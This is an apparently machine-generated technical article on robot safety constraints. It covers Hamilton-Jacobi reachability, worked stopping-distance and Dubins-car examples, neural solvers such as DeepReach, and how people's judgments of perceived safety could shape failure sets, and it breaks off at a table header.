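# Defining and Learning Safety Constraints for Robots with Reachability Analysis and Human Judgments of Safety

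## What a robot safety constraint is and how one is built

A robot safety constraint is a limit on what a robot may do, whatever its task, to prevent collisions, spills and other outcomes that its designers have ruled out. Engineers write many such constraints by hand, as speed limits or minimum distances. Hamilton-Jacobi reachability analysis, a method from control theory, instead calculates the limit from a model of how the robot moves and a description of what counts as failure. Nobody has written that description for much of what people want from a robot in a kitchen or a hospital. People can supply it by stopping the robot, rating its behaviour, labelling pictures or giving instructions. They can also show what limit they would set themselves, which often differs from the one calculated from the physics.

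The vocabulary comes from control theory. The state of a robot is the list of numbers that matter for its future motion, such as position, heading and speed. The control is whatever the robot can command at each moment, within the limits of its motors and brakes. A disturbance is an influence the robot does not control, such as wind, a slippery floor or a person's movement. The dynamics, ẋ = f(x, u, w), describe how the state x changes under the control u and the disturbance w, where ẋ is the state's rate of change. The nominal policy is the controller used to carry out the task, and is now often a neural network.

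The failure set contains the states that count as failure in themselves. These can include more than collisions, and they can depend on the task. *SafeVLA-Bench* (Fan, Xu and colleagues, 2026), a set of safety checks for simulated robot arms, counts it as a violation if a contact force exceeds 200 newtons, if the arm shifts an uninvolved object by more than 5 mm, or if it tilts a held object by more than 15 degrees while moving it. The tilt check is dropped when the task is to put a bottle into a wine rack, because that requires tilting the bottle.

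### States from which failure is unavoidable

Suppose a robot is moving toward a person along a straight line. The gap between them is d, the robot's speed is v, and its brakes can slow it at a rate a. Full braking takes v/a seconds at an average speed of v/2, so the robot travels v²/(2a) before it stops. If the person does not move, the closest approach is d − v²/(2a). A robot moving at 2 m/s and braking at 5 m/s² needs 0.4 m to stop.

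If the robot is 0.3 m from the person at that speed, a check only for overlap between the two will still pass. But even if the robot brakes as hard as it can, it will reach the person a fifth of a second later, still moving at 1 m/s. *Human-AI Safety* (2024) calls this the fundamental problem of safety-critical control: an action that violates no constraint now can lead to a state from which a later failure is unavoidable.

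So we also need the unsafe set, which contains every state from which no available control can be guaranteed to avoid the failure set. *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis* (2025) describes these as states from which the robot is "doomed" to fail despite its best efforts. The unsafe set includes the failure set, since a robot that has already hit someone can no longer avoid doing so. The safe set is everything outside the unsafe set. Motion planning has an older name for the doomed states, which comes from the paper *Inevitable collision states*. The paper defines such a state as one from which a collision eventually occurs whatever trajectory the robot follows.

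The robot's dynamics determine how much larger the unsafe set is than the failure set. For the braking robot, the difference grows with the square of the speed, from 0.1 m at 1 m/s to 0.4 m at 2 m/s and 1.6 m at 4 m/s. *The region of inevitable collision*, a textbook section, adds the limiting case of a driftless system, which stays put as soon as its controls are zero. The unsafe set then contains only the obstacles themselves, so checking for overlap with them is enough. The unsafe set also depends on the robot's direction of motion. *Learning Reachability-Based Safety Representations for Real-Time Robot Navigation* (Derajić, 2026) uses the same example with a wall in place of the person, and a robot moving away from the wall is safe at any distance from it.

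McPherson, Scobee and colleagues (2018), in *Modeling Supervisor Safe Sets for Improving Collaboration in Human-Robot Teams*, call a set of states viable if a robot starting from any state in the set can stay in it forever. For example, the states in which the gap is at least the stopping distance form a viable set. When the robot brakes fully, the gap and the remaining stopping distance shrink by the same amount, so the robot stays in the set until it stops, and it can then remain still. The states with a gap of more than 0.1 m do not form a viable set, because they include a robot with a 0.2 m gap moving at 2 m/s, which cannot stop in time. The safe set is the largest viable set that contains no failure states.

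A state belongs to the safe set if the robot can avoid failure from it, but a nominal policy that keeps driving will still leave the set. Viability also does not guarantee that the robot can reach its goal. A car that cannot reverse is stuck once it has driven into a dead-end alley, but it can still avoid failure by stopping.

Requiring safety for ever is also a strong demand when other things move. Suppose the person may step toward the robot at up to 0.5 m/s. The person can close another 0.2 m during the 0.4 seconds of braking, so the robot needs a gap of 0.6 m instead of 0.4 m. But the person can also keep walking after the robot has stopped. If any contact counts as failure, no gap is large enough for a robot that can only brake, and the safe set is empty. The analyst then has to define failure more narrowly, as contact while the robot is moving, or require safety only for a limited time.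 *Safe Motion using Viability Kernels* similarly concludes that safety for ever is impossible to ensure in general for robots among obstacles, though its method achieves it in two special cases.

### Why a learned policy needs a separate constraint

Many robot policies today are vision-language-action models, neural networks that turn camera images and a written instruction into movements. They learn largely by imitating demonstrations, so a nominal policy trained only on safe demonstrations might learn to act safely.

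Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *LIBERO-Safety*, tested that hope fairly directly in simulation. They generated 19,664 demonstrations with a motion planner, screened them so that none contained a collision, and trained eight models on them. The most successful model, π0.5, collided in 10.0% of trials in which it had to move around unfamiliar objects in a human hand. The planner, which had privileged access to the simulated scene, collided in none. More data helped a little, as the model's collision rate was 12.7% with 50 demonstrations per task and 10.0% with 500. On a tabletop task with familiar obstacles, rearranging the objects raised the collision rate from 2.7% to 6.3%, while noise in the camera image raised it only to 3.3%.

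When a robot learns by imitation, a small error takes it slightly off the demonstrated path, to a state for which it has less data, and there it errs more. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie, 2025) proves that, for some control problems, any imitator with a smooth, deterministic policy makes errors in execution that exceed its errors on the expert's data by a factor that grows exponentially with the length of the task. This happens even in systems where the effect of a small disturbance fades by itself.

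The theorem covers worst cases, and it is about departure from the expert, which need not mean harm. Policies that commit to several actions at a time, or that draw their actions from a diffusion model, can escape the bound, but using a more sophisticated policy no longer helps where the dynamics may be unstable. Plain imitation also does well if the demonstrations are spread widely enough over the states, but a demonstrator who always starts to brake 1.5 m from the person does not show what to do at 0.5 m.

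The other obvious remedy, penalising failures during training, reduces them but does not eliminate them. Fan and colleagues trained π0.5 further on safety labels, using a method that pushes a model away from the worse of two behaviours. The share of safe episodes on one group of tasks rose from 85.0% to 90.8%, which still left a violation in about one episode in eleven. A penalty reduces failures on average across the situations that came up in training, so a policy can do well on that average and still do badly in a situation that never came up. Task success is no better a guide to safety. Fifteen policies that completed more than 90% of their tabletop tasks violated a safety check in 18–28% of episodes, though some of those violations were slight, since a 6 mm nudge counts. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (2025) identifies the lack of safety guarantees,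 both during learning and in use, as a fundamental limitation of reinforcement learning, in which a policy learns by trial and error from rewards and penalties.

The stopping-distance condition covers every gap and speed, including combinations nobody has tried, and it holds whatever policy drives the robot. It does require a correct braking rate and a correct failure set. If the brakes have worn and deliver only 4 m/s², the robot needs 0.5 m to stop from 2 m/s, and a constraint built on 0.4 m is wrong. Engineers therefore have to trust the model of the robot rather than the policy, but the model is usually much smaller and easier to test. To impose the condition on a policy, they add a safety filter, which *Safety with Agency* (2025) describes as an automated process that monitors the robot and changes the policy's action only where that action would compromise future safety.

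### Physical safety and perceived safety

The same robot can be safe and still look dangerous. Suppose it again approaches at 2 m/s, but the person believes it brakes at 2.5 m/s², half its real rate, and so needs 0.8 m to stop. The person also wants 1 m to spare, so they object when the gap shrinks to 1.8 m. The robot actually needs only 0.4 m to stop, so it could travel another 1.4 m before it had to brake.

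A robot is physically safe if it can still avoid the failure set. Its perceived safety is how safe a person judges it to be, whether or not that judgment is correct. Prabhakar and Billard (2022), in *User-specific, Adaptable Safety Controllers Facilitate User Adoption in Human-Robot Collaboration*, observe that most safety research on collaborative robots deals only with physical safety. They argue that this holds back adoption, because cautious people will not use a robot that seems reckless. Too much caution also discourages use, because people who tolerate more risk lose patience with the robot.

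The person in the example behaves like the supervisor that McPherson and colleagues model, who judges safety using a mental model of the robot's dynamics that may be wrong, and then adds a safety margin. If this supervisor intervenes at a distance between 1.8 m and 0.4 m when the robot would have braked in time, the intervention is unnecessary.

A mistake about the brakes accounts for 0.4 m of the 1.4 m disagreement, and watching the robot stop a few times might correct it. The remaining 1 m is a preferred margin, which someone who knows the brakes perfectly may well keep. Separating the two parts requires objections at two different speeds. At 1 m/s, the same person would object at 1.2 m, because the stopping distance they imagine changes with speed while the margin stays the same.

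People can also judge an unsafe situation to be safe. Someone who believes that the robot brakes at 10 m/s² and wants no margin will consider 0.3 m safe, even though a collision is already certain at that distance. McPherson and colleagues exclude this case by assuming that supervisors are conservative. Without such an assumption, a boundary based on human judgment is safe to use only in addition to the physical one. Prabhakar and Billard propose filters fitted to each user that can work alongside the existing filters for robot and task.

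Pandey, Parasuraman and Doshi (2025), in *Integrating Perceptions*, tried to put both kinds of safety into one number. Their index runs from 0 (unsafe) to 1. For an approaching robot it is

[(d − v²/(2A) − D_min) / (D_max − D_min)]^ρ

with values outside that range cut off. A is the robot's greatest deceleration, D_min is the smallest allowed distance (for instance 0.46 m, the edge of what researchers on personal space call the intimate zone), and D_max is a distance that counts as fully safe (for instance 3.7 m). The exponent ρ is personal: the lower it is, the more closeness the person tolerates. The team fitted ρ to the ratings of 61 people in a mock medical evacuation, where a mobile robot carried 31 of them as casualties while 30 stood by. The average was 0.97 for bystanders and 0.29 for casualties. For the example robot at 1.8 m, those exponents give scores of about 0.30 and 0.70.

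However, the index reaches zero at the same point (0.86 m in this example) for every value of ρ. This personal parameter changes how steeply the index falls to zero. To get a personal boundary from the index, a designer would have to pick a threshold above zero.

The fitted numbers also need care as a measure of what people felt. Pandey and colleagues read the casualties' low ρ as a sign that they felt safer, yet the casualties rated their overall safety at 4.23 out of 7, against 5.46 for the bystanders. Perhaps they felt less safe than the bystanders but safer than the index would predict with a robot that close. The casualties' index fell from 0.88 in the first trial to 0.83 in the second, and the team concludes that repeated exposure made them feel less safe. But their average direct rating of the approach rose from 3.58 to 4.11 out of 5. Prabhakar and Billard suggest that people may grow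 more tolerant as they get used to a robot, but this study does not settle whether they do.

A robot that stops 1.8 m away respects this person's judgment. Any proof that it will not hit them rests on the 0.4 m.

### The steps from failure to constraint

Building a constraint that accounts for both distances takes seven steps. The order below suits cases where the failure is already clear and people's judgments adjust the boundary. When people's labels or instructions define the failure set itself, collecting and fitting them comes before the computation.

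1. State the failure. For the robot on the line, this is contact with the person while the robot is moving.
2. Compute the safe set from the failure set and the dynamics. Here the stopping-distance formula does it, while robots with more complicated motion need general equations for the worst margin that lies ahead.
3. Collect judgments. The person might press a stop button at 1.8 m, rate the approach afterwards, or label images of it.
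4. Fit the set to the judgments, for example by finding the braking rate and the margin that best explain when the person objected.
5. Enforce the set, with a filter that brakes the robot when the nominal policy would not.
6. Check the set before and during use, in states that played no part in the fitting and on brakes that may have worn.
7. Measure what the constraint costs in time and in unfinished tasks. The 1 m margin applies even at a crawl, so a robot that keeps to it will have trouble handing anyone a cup.

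## Computing a safe set from the robot's dynamics and a failure set

A robot that steers, flies or walks rarely has a simple stopping-distance formula, so engineers compute its safe set numerically. Hamilton-Jacobi reachability does this for nonlinear dynamics and failure sets of any shape, and accounts for disturbances. The result describes physical safety under a model, and it reflects people's judgments only if someone used them to choose the failure set.

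The engineer starts by choosing the margin function ℓ, usually the signed distance to the failure set, which is the distance to the set's edge, counted as negative inside the set. Other choices work too, because only the sign of ℓ determines the edge of the safe set. For the robot approaching a person, ℓ = d and ℓ = 2d give the same safe set, although the second doubles every value.

The next inputs are bounds on the robot's controls and on the disturbance. Wider disturbance bounds shrink the safe set, but if the bounds are too narrow and the wind exceeds them, the robot has no safety guarantee. A solver uses ℓ, the bounds and the dynamics to compute the safety value function V, the worst margin the robot will meet if it acts as safely as it can. The safe set is the set of states where V is not negative. The safest control in any state is the one that keeps V highest under the worst disturbance.

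### A game between control and disturbance

*Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability* (Bansal, Chen and colleagues, 2017), a tutorial on the method, describes the problem as a game. One player chooses the control and tries to keep the robot out of the failure set, while the other chooses the disturbance and tries to drive it in. The second player may react to the control at each instant but cannot foresee later controls. Although wind does not react to a robot, the guarantee has to cover every wind that could blow, including the one that turns out to be worst for whatever the robot did.

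Whether the robot ever fails is a yes-or-no question, which is awkward to compute with. The method therefore asks how small the margin gets. For a game that starts in state x at time t and ends at time T,

V(x, t) = min over w, max over u, of the smallest ℓ(x(τ)) for t ≤ τ ≤ T

where w stands for the second player's way of responding to u. A negative V means that the disturbance can force a failure before time T. Papers on reachability usually call the set of such states the backward reachable tube. With an unlimited horizon, it is the unsafe set.

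Trying every sequence of controls and disturbances would be hopeless. Solvers instead use an equation that V must satisfy at every state and time, the Hamilton-Jacobi-Isaacs variational inequality. Bansal and Tomlin (2020), in *DeepReach*, give it in this form, apart from the letters:

min{ ∂V/∂t + max_u min_w ∇V·f(x, u, w), ℓ(x) − V(x, t) } = 0, with V(x, T) = ℓ(x)

The gradient ∇V gives the change in V per unit change in each state variable, and f gives the speed at which each variable changes. Their dot product is the rate at which V changes as the robot moves. The control maximizes this rate (max over u), and the disturbance minimizes it (min over w). The term ∂V/∂t is the rate at which V changes because less time is left in which to fail. While the worst moment is still ahead and both the control and the disturbance act optimally, the two rates sum to zero, because V is already the worst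 margin that those actions will produce.

The term ℓ − V is the present margin minus the worst margin from now until time T. It cannot be negative, because the worst margin is taken over a period that includes the present, and it is zero when the present margin is the worst. Because the outer minimum equals zero, neither term can be negative and at least one must be zero. So either the worst margin is still to come and the forecast V stays constant, or the present margin is the worst. At time T, only the present margin remains, so V equals ℓ.

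If V converges as the horizon grows, ∂V/∂t becomes zero and V(x) describes safety for all time. V does not converge for the person who can keep walking toward the robot at 0.5 m/s, because each extra second of horizon lowers V by 0.5 m.

Many robots act in discrete time steps. Without a disturbance, the equation then becomes

V(s) = min{ ℓ(s), max over a of V(f(s, a)) }

where s is the state, a the action and f(s, a) the next state. *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis* starts from this form. In words, the worst margin from here on is the smaller of the margin here and the worst margin from the best next state.

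### The braking robot checked by hand

The braking robot's state is its gap d and speed v. The gap shrinks at rate v, and the speed falls at rate u, which the robot can set anywhere from 0 to a. The margin is ℓ = d, and the proposed solution is V = d − v²/(2a).

This V rises by 1 per metre of gap and changes by −v/a per unit of speed. Its rate of change along the robot's motion is therefore

1·(−v) + (−v/a)·(−u) = −v + uv/a

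which is largest at u = a, where it equals zero. The formula does not depend on time, so ∂V/∂t is zero as well and the whole first term vanishes. The second term, ℓ − V, equals v²/(2a), which is never negative. The smaller of the two is zero, as the equation requires, and once the robot has stopped, V equals the gap that is left. The same calculation gives the safest control for a moving robot, which is to brake fully.

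The discrete form gives the same answer. With a = 5 m/s², a gap of 0.6 m and a speed of 2 m/s, V = 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2 m. After 0.1 s of full braking, the gap is 0.425 m and the speed is 1.5 m/s, so V is still 0.425 − 0.225 = 0.2 m. If the robot coasts for that time instead, the gap shrinks to 0.4 m while the speed stays at 2 m/s, so V is zero and the robot can still stop in time only if it brakes fully at once.

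With the worn brakes, at 4 m/s², V = d − v²/8, and the edge of the unsafe set moves outward by v²/40, which is 0.4 m at a speed of 4 m/s. A robot 0.45 m from the person at 2 m/s has a value of +0.05 m with the good brakes and −0.05 m with the worn ones, with which it would hit the person at about 0.6 m/s. If the engineer knows only that the braking rate lies between 4 and 5 m/s², they can treat the rate as a disturbance in the game. The minimum over w then always occurs at 4 m/s², so the robot gets the smaller safe set even when its brakes are good.

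### A car that cannot stop

The standard example with steering is the Dubins car, which drives at a fixed speed and can only choose how fast to turn. Its state is a position (p_x, p_y) and a heading θ, and its dynamics are

ṗ_x = v cos θ, ṗ_y = v sin θ, θ̇ = u, with |u| ≤ ω

In *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis*, the car drives at 1 m/s, turns at up to 1.25 radians per second, and must avoid a round obstacle with a radius of 0.5 m.

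The control u appears in only one term of ∇V·f, u·∂V/∂θ. That term is largest when u is at one of its two limits, so the safest steering is always full left or full right, depending on the sign of ∂V/∂θ.

Turning as sharply as it can, the car follows a circle with a radius of 1/1.25 = 0.8 m. Suppose it is heading straight for the centre of the obstacle from a distance D. The centre of its turning circle is 0.8 m to one side of the car, and so √(D² + 0.8²) from the centre of the obstacle. The car avoids the obstacle if that distance is at least 0.8 + 0.5 = 1.3 m, which requires D to be at least about 1.02 m. If the car is any closer, it will hit the obstacle whichever way it turns.

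For each heading, the unsafe set is therefore the round obstacle plus a pointed cap on the side the car is coming from. The tip of the cap is 1.02 m from the obstacle's centre, and its sides curve in to meet the sides of the obstacle. The far side has no cap because a car that has passed the obstacle is already driving away. The cap rotates with the heading, so if we stack the shapes for all headings, the tip spirals around the obstacle. The example code in Bansal and colleagues' tutorial draws a similar spiral set for a Dubins car.

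The field's most common benchmark, Air3D, has one Dubins car chasing another. The evader's turning rate is the control and the pursuer's is the disturbance. Only the cars' relative position and heading matter, so three numbers describe the state. Researchers like the problem because they can derive the boundary of the unsafe set almost entirely by formula and check their solvers against it.

### Solving on a grid

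Most systems have no formula for V. The classical solver lays a grid over the state space, sets V = ℓ at every grid point, and works backwards from the end time in small steps. At each step, it estimates ∇V at every grid point from the neighbouring points, finds the best control and the worst disturbance for that gradient, and uses them to update V without letting it rise. It stops when it reaches the start of the horizon or when V no longer changes.

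The number of grid points grows exponentially with the number of state variables, which soon makes the computation impractical. With 50 points along each axis, two variables need 2,500 points and four need 6.25 million. *Scalable Learning of Safety Guarantees for Autonomous Systems using Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability* (Herbert, Choi and colleagues, 2021) considers a quadcopter with ten state variables, which would need about 10¹⁷ points, or roughly three million years of computation at the paper's estimate of a millisecond per point. Bansal and Tomlin put the practical limit at about five variables. Others have reached seven with very coarse grids, but numerical errors then build up quickly.

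Faster hardware has sped up the computation for systems below that limit. Weekly and Bayen (2026), in *Online Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Onboard the Robot Control Loop*, wrote a solver for graphics processors that computes Air3D in 8.9 milliseconds with 51 points per axis. A chase with four state variables takes 16 milliseconds with 31 points per axis and 222 milliseconds with 51. At the faster speeds, a robot could recompute its unsafe set many times a second as the wind or friction changes, but the exponential growth remains. Weekly and Bayen tried the solver on a simulated fleet of firefighting quadcopters, where it computed which aircraft could reach a fire first. They leave testing the recomputed set as a safety filter to future work.

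Their comparison with an established solver also shows how far grid results can be trusted. On Air3D, the two programs' results differed in four of about 11,200 cells. In the four-variable chase, the new program's unsafe set was 7.1–7.5% smaller until they matched the programs' settings for smoothing and for handling the edge of the grid. The comparison alone cannot show which program was more accurate, but an unsafe set that is too small is dangerous because it leaves out states that are unsafe. Shih, Meier and Rai, in *A Framework for Online Updates to Safe Sets for Uncertain Dynamics*, take the common precaution of counting a state as safe only if V is at least some small positive number ε, which leaves room for errors from the discrete steps.

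### Splitting the problem and reusing old answers

For some robots, engineers can split the computation into smaller problems. Near hover, the quadcopter's motion along each horizontal axis depends on its own set of four variables, and its vertical motion depends on two. Herbert and colleagues therefore solve two problems with four variables and one with two, which reduces the computation time from millions of years to two or three hours. The answer stays exact if each part includes every variable that affects its motion. If the parts influence one another, engineers can treat the missing variables as disturbances, which keeps the result safe but makes it more conservative.

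A careless split has the opposite problem of missing unsafe states. Bansal and Tomlin show that, with three vehicles, combining the unsafe sets computed for each pair misses states in which one pursuer can force two evaders to collide with each other. Each evader could escape the pursuer if the other evader weren't there, but its escape leads into the other's path.

When the model changes, warm-starting can save time by starting the solver from the old V, which may already be close to the new answer, instead of from ℓ. Herbert, Ghosh and colleagues (2019) proved in *Reachability-Based Safety Guarantees using Efficient Initializations* that the computed V is then never higher than the true new V, so the computed unsafe set contains every state in the true unsafe set. If the old V is at least as high as the true new V at every state, the result is exact.

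Suppose wear reduces the robot's braking from 5 to 4 m/s². The old values are now too optimistic, so the theorem guarantees that a solver starting from them will reach the exact answer. If a mechanic then restores the brakes, the values for the worn brakes are too pessimistic, and the theorem guarantees only a conservative answer. The solver still finds the exact answer in this example because a stopped robot has the same value under both models. But if the solver starts at −1 everywhere, V can never rise above −1, and the robot will treat every state as unsafe.

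The solver can also use an adaptive grid, first finding a rough V on a coarse grid and then using it as the starting point on a fine one. After a change in the estimated wind, recomputing V from scratch for the quadcopter's three parts took 3.1 hours on a 2015 laptop. Warm-starting reduced that to 22 minutes, and adding the coarse grid reduced it to 2 minutes.

In a simulated flight, with other programs running alongside, the update took 3.3 minutes on average. To stay safe during the update, the quadcopter withdrew to a smaller region where V was well away from zero. In a simpler test with only vertical motion, a fan on the floor blew the quadcopter upward. The updated set let it fly closer to the ground again because the wind was helping it stay up. The bounds on the wind came from a statistical model with 99.7% confidence, so the safety guarantee holds only with high probability.

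### Discounting the safety equation

A humanoid robot has far too many state variables for a grid, and its dynamics seldom split into independent parts. For such robots, researchers train a neural network to approximate V, often with reinforcement learning methods.

These methods typically start with a guess for V and repeatedly replace it with the right-hand side of the discrete equation. The plain safety equation is a poor basis for this because it has more than one solution. For example, if ℓ never falls below −1, then V = −1 everywhere is a solution, since the smaller of ℓ(s) and −1 is always −1. Once a network reaches this solution, further updates don't change it.

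In 2019 Fisac and colleagues proposed a discounted version:

V(s) = (1 − γ) ℓ(s) + γ min{ ℓ(s), max over a of V(f(s, a)) }

with γ between 0 and 1. Suppose two guesses for V differ by at most e in any state. Their best next values then also differ by at most e, and taking the minimum with ℓ cannot widen the gap. Multiplying by γ shrinks it to at most γe. Mathematicians call such an update a contraction. Every round brings any two guesses closer together, so there is exactly one solution, and repeated updates lead to it from any start.

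However, the discounted V is too high, because the discounted equation mixes the present margin into every value, and the present margin is never lower than the worst one. Suppose failure is unavoidable from some state, and the margin stays at 1 for k more steps and then drops to −1 permanently. The state's true value is −1, but its discounted value is 1 − 2γᵏ. With γ = 0.9, this is negative only if the failure is at most 6 steps away, so the robot will treat the state as safe 7 steps before the crash. With γ = 0.99, it is negative up to 68 steps before the failure. The Dubins car above uses 0.05-second steps, so it would have 0.3 and 3.4 seconds of warning, respectively.

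Raising γ toward 1 removes the optimism but weakens the contraction. Reducing an initial error to a hundredth of its size takes about 44 rounds at γ = 0.9 and about 460 at γ = 0.99. In practice, researchers start with a low γ and raise it during training. *Reachability-Preserving Bellman Operator for the Discounted Reach-Cost Value Function* (2026) addresses the general problem of finding an equation that learning methods can solve without changing what its solution means.

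Shih and colleagues use discounting for robots whose mass or inertia is uncertain. They train a safety policy that takes these quantities as inputs. During operation, the robot simulates this policy forward from its current state under several plausible masses and uses the worst margin it finds as the state's value. As the robot learns more about its mass, the range of plausible masses narrows and the safe set grows. They tested this only in simulation, on a quadrotor with eight state variables and a three-link arm with six.

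### Neural networks that solve the equation directly

DeepReach, the method that Bansal and Tomlin introduced in 2020, keeps the continuous equation and trains a network V_θ(x, t) to satisfy it. No solved examples are needed. *Implicit DeepReach Without Implicit Differentiation* (2026) gives the usual training loss as a sum of two averages over randomly sampled states, here with κ as the weight of the second:

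average of ( min{ ∂V_θ/∂t + max_u min_w ∇V_θ·f, ℓ − V_θ } )² + κ · average of ( V_θ(x, T) − ℓ(x) )²

The first average measures how much the network violates the equation. The second measures how far the network's output is from ℓ at the end time, which rules out solutions such as V = −1 everywhere. Training starts at the end time and moves gradually to earlier times. The network uses sine functions instead of the usual piecewise-linear units because the loss depends on the gradient of V_θ, and piecewise-linear networks represent gradients badly.

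On Air3D, DeepReach misclassified 0.43% of the volume after 16 hours of training. Bansal and Tomlin then described the same chase with six variables, three for each car. Training took 17 hours and the error barely changed. They conclude that the computation required depends more on how complicated V is than on the number of variables. The test was favourable, though, because the six-variable problem is the three-variable one in different coordinates. They also tried two harder problems. The three vehicles described above needed nine variables and 20 hours of training, and two cars passing a stranded vehicle on a narrow road needed ten variables and 25 hours. No grid solution exists for either problem, so the evidence is that the outcomes of simulated runs matched the predictions from V.

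Later work has modified this method. *Boundary Sampling to Learn Predictive Safety Filters via Pontryagin's Maximum Principle* (2026) uses a network of the form V_θ = ℓ + (T − t)·Π_θ, where Π_θ is the learned part. V_θ equals ℓ at the end time whatever Π_θ is, so training can focus on the equation. The paper also notes that DeepReach still needs a great deal of data to find the edge of the unsafe set for complex systems. *Implicit DeepReach Without Implicit Differentiation* points out that most neural methods assume a simple formula for the best control and worst disturbance, like the Dubins car's full left or full right. *Gradient-Free Neural Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability for Scalable Safety-Critical Control* (2026) works in discrete time and so doesn't need accurate gradients. It reports accurate value functions on benchmarks with up to 80 dimensions, and success on small-scale car racing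 from sensor inputs with more than 16,000 numbers. Other researchers apply the discrete equation to the latent state of a world model to handle failures that only show up in camera images.

### λ-reachability on a humanoid robot

Both the plain and the discounted update use a one-step lookahead. If a robot is going to fall in 60 steps, information about the fall has to pass back through 60 successive estimates, each of them noisy. *λ-Reachability* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) extends the lookahead beyond one step.

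For each training state, the algorithm draws a random number of steps n with mean 1/(1 − λ) and takes the worst margin the robot met during those steps. With probability δⁿ, it also includes the network's current estimate for the state the robot reached after n steps. The update uses a single step when λ = 0, and the worst margin of the whole recorded run as λ approaches 1.

The update is a contraction for any δ below 1, and its solution approaches the undiscounted value as λ approaches 1. Accuracy and stability so depend on different settings, whereas γ controls both. Each update multiplies the gap between two guesses by at most the average of δⁿ. With λ and δ both at 0.99, as in the main experiments, that average is about 0.5, so each update at least halves the gap. A single-step update with the same δ guarantees only a 1% reduction.

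The test robot was a Unitree G1 humanoid with 37 degrees of freedom. Its three tasks were balancing on flat ground, balancing on slopes and stairs, and avoiding balls thrown at it. The table gives the share of doomed states that each method labelled safe. The last column is for a network trained directly on the outcomes of complete runs, which are often unavailable in practice.

| Task | λ-reachability, λ = 0.99 | One-step discounted update | Trained on complete runs |
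|---|---|---|---|
| Flat ground, simulated | 0.2% | 49.3% | 0.1% |
| Slopes and stairs, simulated | 6.5% | 59.7% | 2.7% |
| Thrown balls, simulated | 6.1% | 60.5% | 2.1% |
| Flat ground, real robot | 20.3% | 45.2% | 19.9% |
| Thrown balls, real robot | 30.5% | 72.2% | 23.2% |

The gain over the one-step update is large everywhere. But the networks learned only in simulation, and on the real robot even the better method missed between a fifth and a third of the states from which failure was unavoidable. A shorter look-ahead (λ = 0.5) did slightly better on real flat ground, missing 18.8%. Chen and colleagues suspect that noisy sensors make the distant future too hard to predict there.

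Their V is also narrower than the one in the variational inequality, because it gives the worst margin under one fixed walking policy. "Doomed" therefore means that the robot will fall or be hit if it follows this policy, though a better recovery controller might save it. This V is the right quantity for a monitor that warns of an impending fall, but it can overstate the unsafe set and does not supply the safest control.

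### Learning from exact solutions

Derajić instead uses a grid solver to compute V for many small environments, then trains a network to reproduce the results. This slow work happens before the robot moves. During operation, the network takes in the obstacles the robot currently detects and returns a safety function fast enough for the controller to use at every step.

V is never higher than ℓ, so it equals ℓ minus a nonnegative correction. The robot can compute ℓ directly from its distance to the obstacles, so the network learns only the correction. For the braking robot, the correction is the stopping distance v²/(2a). Even when the network is wrong, it cannot label a state inside a detected obstacle as safe.

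It can still get the stopping distance wrong. If it returns 0.3 m when the true distance is 0.4 m, it will classify a robot 0.35 m away as safe even though a collision is certain. The design therefore prevents this misclassification in the failure set, but not in the rest of the unsafe set.

In simulation and on real ground and aerial robots, Derajić's controllers avoided collisions better than controllers based on distance alone or on hand-designed rules. The advantage was greatest with moving obstacles and when the controller planned only a short way ahead. The first four of the dissertation's five methods need a grid solver, which restricted them to simple robot models. The fifth instead searches through sequences of extreme controls, because for many robots, including the Dubins car, the best control lies at a limit. This search produced training values for systems with up to 13 state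 variables.

### Guarantees that a learned value function loses

With an exact V, a robot that starts in the safe set and applies the safest control at the edge will stay inside, as long as the model and its bounds hold. A grid solution only approximates V, but its error shrinks as the grid gets finer. A neural network has no such guarantee. Bansal and Tomlin acknowledge that DeepReach will inevitably make prediction errors, which makes theoretical safety guarantees hard to give. According to *ConDR* (2026), neural solvers recover the exact V only in the limit where their violation of the equation goes to zero over the whole domain.

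Training does not achieve this, because the loss is an average over sampled states and can be small even if the violation is large at some state. *Forward Trajectory Steering for Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis* (2026) mentions adversarial losses as an alternative to the squared loss, but these too can only penalise errors found during training.

A small error matters most near the edge of the safe set, which is also where a safety filter intervenes. Suppose a robot moving at 2 m/s needs 0.4 m to stop, but a network estimates 0.35 m. The filter will start full braking only when the gap is 0.35 m, and the robot will hit the person at 0.7 m/s. Even millimetre accuracy at a gap of 3 m would not prevent this. With warm-starting, the errors fall on the cautious side, but the engineer cannot assume the same of a network's errors.

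Errors in the network also affect the safest control, because it depends on the gradient of V. If ∂V/∂θ has the wrong sign for a Dubins car close to the obstacle, the car turns left when only a right turn would clear the obstacle. It can then crash from a safe state that the network labelled correctly. The set where V_θ is not negative may also no longer be viable, because it can contain states from which every control leads out of the set. A control barrier function built from such a network has the same weakness.

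So a learned V needs its own checks before anyone relies on it. *ConDR* identifies unsafe states that a network labels safe as the errors a real control system must protect against. Labelling a safe state unsafe delays the robot or makes it take a detour.

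## Choosing what to ask people about a robot's safety

Every method for computing V requires someone to supply a margin function ℓ first. If failure means a collision, an engineer can define ℓ from measured distances. If failure means a spill or a frightened patient, the engineer has to get the information needed to define ℓ from people, and decide what to ask them.

### Four explanations for one objection

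The person who objects when a robot approaching at 2 m/s is still 1.8 m away may underrate its brakes or want room to spare. They may also count any approach within 1 m as a failure, not only contact. Or they may know that the brakes usually slow the robot at 5 m/s² but sometimes at less, and be unwilling to take that risk. So an objection can depend on the failure set, the person's mental model of the robot, the margin they want and the risk they accept. Engineers can measure the robot's real braking rate on a test track, so they don't need to ask people about it.

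Objections at two speeds are enough to distinguish the braking a person imagines from the margin they want, but no number of objections can show whether that margin is really part of their failure set. One person might count anything within 1 m as failure, while another fears only contact but wants V to stay above 1 m. For the first person, ℓ is d − 1 instead of d. Since V is the smallest ℓ the robot will meet, subtracting 1 from ℓ everywhere also subtracts 1 from V everywhere. The two people therefore have the same boundary and would press a stop button at the same moment at every speed.

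The difference still matters because a preferred margin may shrink as the person gets used to the robot, whereas a metre that protects a patient's drip line should stay. Somebody has to ask which kind of margin it is.

### What each signal costs and leaves open

The table compares seven ways of getting a judgment from a person, based on reasoning about what each signal records rather than on an experiment.

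| Signal | What it helps to learn | Cost to the person | What stays ambiguous |
|---|---|---|---|
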